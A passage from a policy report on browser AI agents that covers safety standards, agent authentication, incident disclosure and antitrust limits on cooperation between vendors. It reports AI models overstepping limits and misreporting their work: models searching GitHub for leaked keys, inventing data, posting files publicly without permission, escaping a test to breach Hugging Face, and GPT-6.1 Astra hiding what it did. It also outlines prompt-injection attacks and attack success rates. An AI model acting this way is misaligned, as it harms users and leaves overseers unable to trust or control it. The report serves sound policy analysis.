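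| EU order on Android | Certification for some features | Rival assistants | Google or an independent body |
| French opinion | Standards for shopping agents should be as open as security allows | Nobody, since it is only advice | – |

The American conditions protect records of what people searched for, and they are sensible for that purpose. Mehta insisted on yearly checks because an audit might find a leak only after the damage was done. But the conditions don't cover how an agent behaves, so a company could pass every audit and still offer an agent that obeys any instruction hidden in a hotel review.

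The British criteria could do more, because they apply to the assistant itself, but much depends on how the CMA writes them. Criteria designed for search engines might cover encryption and links to malicious sites, but not whether an assistant can be tricked into sending someone's email to a stranger. If the CMA did require a test for this, the prospect of a place on the screen would give companies a commercial reason to pass it, which no other measure does.

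None of the conditions applies to Gemini in Chrome, the agent that most people can reach most easily. Competition authorities deal with access, so they set conditions for the companies that ask for it, and Google doesn't need permission to use its own browser. The result is still uneven, and the CMA could easily correct it by applying to Gemini whatever test it sets for other agents.

The one-year limit in the American judgment might improve security by accident. Ordinary users can't tell which agent resists attacks best, but Apple and Samsung employ security engineers who can, and they could ask each bidder for test results before choosing a default assistant for the year. A company whose agent had done badly would then lose millions of users at once instead of a few at a time. Phone makers may not give security that much weight, though, since Google is still allowed to pay them and a large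 enough payment could make up for a poor result.

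## Are safety practices becoming shared standards or selling points?

By late 2026, vendors of AI agents had few safety practices in common. Google's and OpenAI's agents both stopped before making a purchase, but vendors differed on how agents should identify themselves, which attacks count as security flaws and which incidents to report. Standards bodies had done more to connect agents to websites and other software than to make agents safe. OpenAI and Anthropic called for common safety rules, but mainly for the development of powerful models. American officials suspected the two companies of trying to keep rivals out.

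### How a practice becomes common

A dominant vendor can impose a practice on other companies, as Google did when Chrome labelled unencrypted websites and required public logs of certificates. The vendor needs enough users that other companies depend on access to them, and a way to penalise companies that refuse. Google has both for agents that run as Chrome extensions. It could require every such agent to ask the user before paying for something, and block those that don't.

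But Google would then be writing rules for its own competitors. Manifest V3, its last big change to the rules for extensions, shows why that is a problem. The change stopped extensions from running code downloaded from elsewhere, which makes extensions easier to vet. It also limited how extensions can block web requests, which weakened some ad blockers and so suited Google's advertising business.

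Vendors can also agree on a practice, but each has to trust that the others will keep to it, so compliance must be easy to check. Anyone can test whether an agent asks the user before buying something, but outsiders can't easily check whether a company has trained its model thoroughly to resist hidden instructions. Some cooperation has begun. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had been working on safety with Google DeepMind and Anthropic for several weeks (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*).

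Lawmakers can set standards without the vendors' agreement, but they need a definition that a regulator can apply. They have so far concentrated on powerful models rather than agents in browsers. In August 2026 the EU gained powers to inspect AI models, restrict their sale and fine their makers. An article republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, describes an American bill that would make companies keep the ability to shut down or slow their models. Such laws already affect what companies publish. In May, OpenAI (2026) released a document explaining how its practices match Californian and European requirements. According to the document, some of these practices go further than the law, so companies can still use safety as a selling point by exceeding the legal minimum.

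Payment companies can get a practice adopted without requiring it, by deciding who bears the losses. In October 2015 the American card networks made shops and banks that had not adopted chip cards pay for more of the fraud committed with counterfeit cards. Visa later reported that this kind of fraud had fallen by about three-quarters at shops that had upgraded. The networks could similarly charge an agent's vendor for any purchase the agent made without the customer's approval.

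Insurers could charge lower premiums for safer agents, but they need records of past losses to set prices, and few exist because agents are so new. In late 2025 some American insurers instead asked regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from business policies, which protects insurers but gives vendors no guidance on what to improve.

Large employers can refuse to use a product, and in December 2025 the research firm Gartner advised companies to block AI browsers for the time being. A contract that required agents to pass a particular attack test would probably achieve more than a ban, because vendors would know what they had to do to win the sale.

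### The state of each practice

| Practice | Status in late 2026 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Agents identify themselves to websites | Contested | OpenAI signs some of its agents' requests; Perplexity chose not to reveal Comet's agent to Amazon |
| The user approves purchases | Common, with exceptions | Google and OpenAI both designed their agents to ask; Comet skipped this in some tests |
| The user approves other actions | Contested | Anthropic replaced most approvals with a classifier; Google asks at sensitive steps |
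| Agents keep data from different sites apart | Proprietary | Google designed its own limits for Chrome |
| Vendors publish attack rates | Proprietary | Anthropic publishes them; Google measures but has not published them |
| Vendors pay for reports of flaws | Common | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all run reward programmes |
| Vendors treat prompt injection as a flaw | Contested | OpenAI declined a report that lacked a complete attack |
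| Vendors report incidents | Contested | OpenAI set its own deadlines; laws cover only some cases |

Agent vendors could end up with the same practice for keeping data from different sites apart without ever agreeing on one. Browser makers did this with the same-origin policy, which Netscape introduced in 1995 and others copied. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, didn't publish a formal definition of an origin until 2011. Rivals had a strong reason to copy Netscape because websites needed to work in every browser. Agent vendors have less reason to copy each other, because a shop's page works equally well whether or not the agent keeps track of which site each piece of data came from.

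Attack success rates would be hard to compare even if every vendor published them. In January 2025 the American government's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested attacks on an agent that ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time, while the strongest one the testers developed for this model worked 81% of the time. Trying each attack 25 times raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. An honest vendor could therefore report a very different score depending on which attacks it chose and how many times it tried them.

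The rules for disclosing flaws come from ordinary software. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' products, normally gives a vendor 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. This works well when a patch removes the bug permanently. But a fix for prompt injection may stop one wording of an attack and fail against another, as Brave found with Comet, so the finder and the vendor can reasonably disagree about whether the problem is solved.

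The most recent change is in incident reporting. On 16 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed six cases of misbehaviour by its models. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes one in which a model searched the code-sharing site GitHub for leaked access keys and invented earnings data when it couldn't find the real figures. In another, models put files on public hosting sites without asking the user, partly to get results from an image search. A browser agent could easily do the same harm if, for example, a user asked it to find a chair like the one in a family photo and it posted the photo publicly without asking.

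OpenAI now promises to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases involving other companies will take longer. Fried and Sabin quote Kai Chen, a research lead at OpenAI, as saying that the industry has no common framework with explicit disclosure standards. OpenAI still decides which cases to publish, though employees who disagree can appeal to senior leaders.

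California's law would miss many of the incidents that matter most to users of browser agents. It gives developers of the most powerful models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", but defines the term around catastrophic risks and physical injury. If an agent sent one customer's tax return to a thief, the incident would not qualify. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) sets out OpenAI's proposal for prompt notice to victims, but the proposal covers organisations whose protected systems a model breaks into during development or testing, so it wouldn't help that customer either.

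From 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires makers of software, including browsers, to notify the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in their product. The Act was written with conventional flaws in mind, and it is unclear whether a model's tendency to follow instructions on a web page counts as a vulnerability under it. A regulator could settle that with brief guidance.

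### How an agent can prove who runs it

The IETF's Web Bot Auth working group is trying to replace the user-agent string, over which Amazon and Perplexity fought, with a digital signature, which is much harder to forge. The method has three steps:

1. The company behind the agent creates two matching digital keys. It keeps one secret and publishes the other at a known web address.
2. When the agent asks a website for a page, it uses the secret key to sign parts of the request, such as the site's name and the time.
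3. The website fetches the published key and checks that the signature matches.

A match shows that the request came from someone who holds the secret key. The signature covers the site's name and has an expiry time, so a criminal who copied it couldn't use it on another site or after it expired.

*HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) proposed a version of this in June. The proposal comes from Google, where Major works, and Cloudflare, according to the explainer *web-bot-auth*. The explainer also reports that OpenAI signs requests from Operator, its earlier browsing agent, and that Google is experimenting with signatures for its own agent. Cloudflare, Amazon's cloud business and the hosting company Vercel can already check these signatures.

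Companies are therefore using the method before the standard is finished. The IETF group planned to submit its main specifications for approval in April 2026 and its operational advice in August, according to its charter and timetable, *Web Bot Auth*. It appears to have missed both dates. In April, Nottingham's *Use Cases for Authentication of Web Bots* (2026) still listed possible uses to help the group settle its scope. TinyFish, a company that builds web agents, later noted that the group had not yet adopted the June proposal.

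Even the finished standard will leave a lot undecided. The IETF group has ruled out identifying the user, describing what a bot intends to do, tracking bots' reputations, and detecting bots that don't take part. A valid signature might therefore prove that an order came from OpenAI's agent, but not that the customer wanted it. If a fake review leads the agent to buy ten T-shirts instead of one, the order will still have a valid signature.

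Signing also suits cloud agents better than agents inside a browser. OpenAI can keep the secret key for a cloud agent on its servers. An agent that works through the user's browser, as Comet's does, would need either a key on the user's computer, where someone could extract it, or a signature from the company's servers for each request. So the agents most likely to use a customer's logged-in accounts are the hardest to identify reliably.

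Some engineers want to keep websites from using identification to block rivals. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes a system that would let a website separate wanted from unwanted traffic, and limit how many requests it accepts, without linking a request to a particular sender. This would make it harder for Amazon to single out Perplexity's agent, but also harder to trace a mistaken order to the company responsible.

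Cloudflare may have more power than any browser maker over whether agents sign their requests, because many websites use its tools to control bots. If its customers started blocking unsigned agents, vendors would have to sign their requests, whatever the IETF decided. Cloudflare would also profit. The IETF at least works in public and lets anyone take part, and the group's charter requires it to consider the effects on the openness of the web.

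### Standards for connection and standards for safety

| Body | Main work on agents | Purpose | Who writes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic AI Foundation | Model Context Protocol | Connecting agents to tools and data | The protocol's maintainers, originally at Anthropic, with other companies |
| W3C community group | WebMCP | Letting websites offer functions to agents | Mainly engineers at Google and Microsoft |
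| IETF | Web Bot Auth | Identifying agents | Volunteers, including people from Google, Cloudflare and Cisco |
| NIST | Guidance and research on agent security | Safety | Government staff, after asking companies and the public for comments |

In November 2024 Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which gives agents a common way to use outside services such as a calendar or a customer database. Connecting ten agents to 100 services would otherwise take 1,000 separate connectors, but with MCP each agent and each service adds support once, for a total of 110 implementations. Within five months, OpenAI and Google had both said they would adopt it. In December 2025 Anthropic gave MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation, which it had set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block under the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after open-source projects. Google, Microsoft, Amazon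 and Cloudflare joined as members.

MCP includes some safety rules, but relies on the companies that use it to follow them. Its specification calls for applications to get the user's consent before an agent uses a tool, but states that the protocol can't enforce this. A tool can carry a label that marks it as read-only, but the specification says applications shouldn't trust such labels unless they trust the service that supplied them. Otherwise, someone who builds a malicious tool could mislead applications by labeling it read-only.

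WebMCP applies a similar idea to web pages. At present, an agent has to work out which button on an airline's site searches for flights. With WebMCP, the airline could offer a "search flights" function that takes two airports and a date, to help the agent make fewer mistakes. A community group at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops standards for web pages, is working on WebMCP, but the group's drafts are not official W3C standards.

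A proper description of each function might help security a little, because a browser could more easily recognise a function that makes a payment and stop for approval. But the model also reads these descriptions, so an attacker can put an instruction in one. Defences such as SPIDES need websites to label which parts of a page came from strangers. Google and Microsoft could add these labels to a future version of WebMCP, and they might take little extra work for a website that already describes its functions to agents.

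NIST, the American standards agency, has worked the most directly on safety. In January 2026 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked for evidence on how to secure agents, and in February it launched an initiative on agent standards. NIST's cybersecurity centre also proposed a project that month on how companies should identify their agents and control what each may do. These were early steps, and NIST can't force companies to follow its advice. But American government agencies have to follow its security rules for their own systems, so if NIST wrote similar rules for agents, vendors that wanted government customers would have a reason to comply.

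Connection standards have progressed faster because a company benefits as soon as it adopts one. When OpenAI adopted MCP, its agents could use services that other people had already connected. A safety standard costs money or slows the product straight away, and the company benefits only when the standard prevents an attack.

### For and against competing on safety

A vendor that can advertise safety has a reason to pay for it. Anthropic has published falling attack rates since 2025, and a rise would embarrass the company. Rivals also look for each other's flaws, as Brave did with Comet. Competition lets companies try different methods before anyone knows which is best. A standard written in 2025 might have required every agent to ask before each click, which could have caused approval fatigue.

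The main objection is that buyers can't compare companies' safety claims. In August 2026 OpenAI paused some of its work on new models over safety concerns, a few days after Anthropic had insisted that its safeguards were good enough that it didn't need to slow down. Outsiders couldn't tell whether Anthropic was safer or only more confident. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public.

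Companies may also keep useful defences private. Suppose Anthropic finds a sentence that makes Claude forward a user's email, and trains Claude to ignore it. The same sentence might still work on Comet. Anthropic's lead depends partly on its library of such attacks, so it has a commercial reason not to share them, even though sharing would protect more people.

Whether competition spreads a safeguard depends on what users can see. As an invented example, suppose vendors A and B are each considering a safeguard that costs $20 million a year. Each vendor that adopts it makes the public more willing to use agents, which is worth $15 million to each vendor. If only one adopts it, $30 million of business moves between them.

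| | Both adopt | Only A adopts | Neither adopts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users notice only that the safeguard makes the agent slower | A +$10m, B +$10m | A −$35m, B +$45m | 0 |
| Users can see that the agent is safer | A +$10m, B +$10m | A +$25m, B −$15m | 0 |

In the first case, business moves to the vendor without the safeguard. Each vendor does better by not adopting it, whatever the other does, so neither adopts it, although both would gain $10 million if they could agree to adopt it. In the second case, business moves to the safer vendor, so both adopt the safeguard without any agreement.

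Safeguards can be expensive enough to affect competition. The monitoring that OpenAI introduced after a security breach in the summer of 2026 uses about 20% more computing, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). A rival could offer a cheaper or faster agent by skipping such monitoring, and few customers would know that was the reason.

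A shared test could combine the advantages of shared standards and selling points. Euro NCAP, a European programme that crash-tests cars and publishes the results as star ratings, gave the Rover 100 one star in 1997. Sales collapsed, and Rover dropped the model within about a year. Carmakers kept their designs to themselves and competed hard on safety, but they all faced the same crash test. A test for agents would constantly need new attacks, because vendors would train their models on the old ones. An independent body would also have to keep some attacks secret.

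### What antitrust law lets rivals agree on

A safety motive doesn't make an agreement between rivals legal under Section 1 of the Sherman Act. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional society had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court held that the society couldn't defend the ban by claiming that competition itself was harmful.

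Companies can also misuse safety standards to exclude a competitor. In the early 1980s, makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring wanted to keep plastic pipes out of an influential American fire safety code. They paid for about 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote against plastic at its annual meeting. The proposal to allow plastic pipes lost by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that the steel makers could be liable under antitrust law. Plastic pipes might have been more dangerous in a fire, but neutral experts should have decided that, rather than people recruited by a competitor.

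An agreement between competitors can also make products worse. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. All three had the technology to clean it further. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the cartel. Antitrust law therefore protects safety when it stops vendors from agreeing to limit how safe they make their products.

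Applied to agents, these cases suggest roughly the following:

| Possible agreement | Antitrust risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Share examples of text that hijacks agents | Low | It helps every vendor's defences and doesn't affect prices or features |
| Use the same attack test and publish the results | Low | It makes competition on safety easier |
| Always ask before a payment | Fairly low, if anyone can join the talks and vendors may do more | It sets a minimum |
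| Admit only agents that a vendors' committee has certified | Depends on who sits on the committee | Incumbents could use it to exclude newcomers |
| Delay a new feature until all the vendors are ready | High | It directly limits competition |

US antitrust agencies had already accepted the principle behind the first row. In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to break antitrust law.

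The 2026 debate was mostly about the last row. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*, reports that Senators Banks and Schiff introduced a bill in July with a narrow exemption for AI companies that share information on threats. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow development of the most powerful models. AI companies then asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. "Moat-digging" means building barriers against competitors.

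Enforcers were sceptical but had not ruled out cooperation. In September the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for safety rules and antitrust exemptions at the same time (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The EU's competition chief argued that competition reduces the risks of AI, and at about the same time a senior American official said enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem (Law360, *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*).

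Ferguson's suspicion is understandable but proves little, because a company would ask for both rules and an exemption whether it sincerely believed that racing was dangerous or wanted to protect its lead. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse and suggests how to structure safety talks without granting it.

Many lawyers think antitrust law already lets companies cooperate a good deal on AI safety. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law offers several routes, with different degrees of protection and oversight. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a group of antitrust experts, who most commonly answered that companies need guidance from the antitrust agencies but no exemption from the law. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department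 tells companies in advance whether it would challenge a plan. One warned that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. The Chamber represents businesses and did not name the experts, so their answers are only a rough guide to legal opinion.

Commercial incentives probably do more than antitrust law to keep browser-agent vendors from sharing attacks and adopting a common test. Such a test would help the vendor with the best results and embarrass the others. Cooperating would carry little legal risk, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic can afford the lawyers to design a scheme. A favourable letter from the Justice Department would still be useful, because vendors could no longer use antitrust law as an excuse.

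### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. In OpenAI's tests, it had followed instructions too loosely and hidden what it had or hadn't done. Gangwar (2026) reported in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that it had also used outside services for things beyond its task without asking permission. These are serious faults in a model that might run an agent. If someone asked it to compare hotels, it might book one and then give a false account of what it did.

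The decision is evidence that competition does not always override safety. OpenAI expected GPT-6.1 Astra to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help, an ability that companies selling agents compete on. It gave up the launch the day before its developer conference, where it could have announced the model.

But OpenAI gave up less than it might seem, because it already had a new model to offer in GPT-6 Astra, which had gone on sale earlier that month. The delay was also short. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195* (2026). OpenAI's earlier slowdown was also brief. In August it paused parts of its work on Astra because of the model's hacking abilities, but GPT-6 Astra was on sale within weeks. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described the pause as possibly the first public case of a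 leading AI company slowing a model for that reason.

OpenAI also had commercial reasons to hold the model back, so a company that cared only about profit might have made the same decision. Customers would soon notice an agent that ignored their instructions, and businesses would be reluctant to give it access to their accounts. OpenAI had also disclosed that summer that its models had escaped a test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Another incident so soon could have been very expensive.

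In a post summarised in *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI argued that a company that holds back alone can lose ground to competitors. It proposed that all developers prove their safeguards work before passing agreed limits, but did not say where the first limit should be. OpenAI has an obvious interest in slowing its rivals whenever it slows down, but its argument is sound, for the same reason that neither vendor adopts the safeguard in the first row of the example above.

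The case is weakest as evidence about prompt injection, because deception and disobedience show up in a company's own tests and annoy its customers, while a hijacked agent may leave no trace. The evidence would be much stronger if a vendor decided that hidden text could too easily take control of an agent customers already liked, and held the agent back for that reason.
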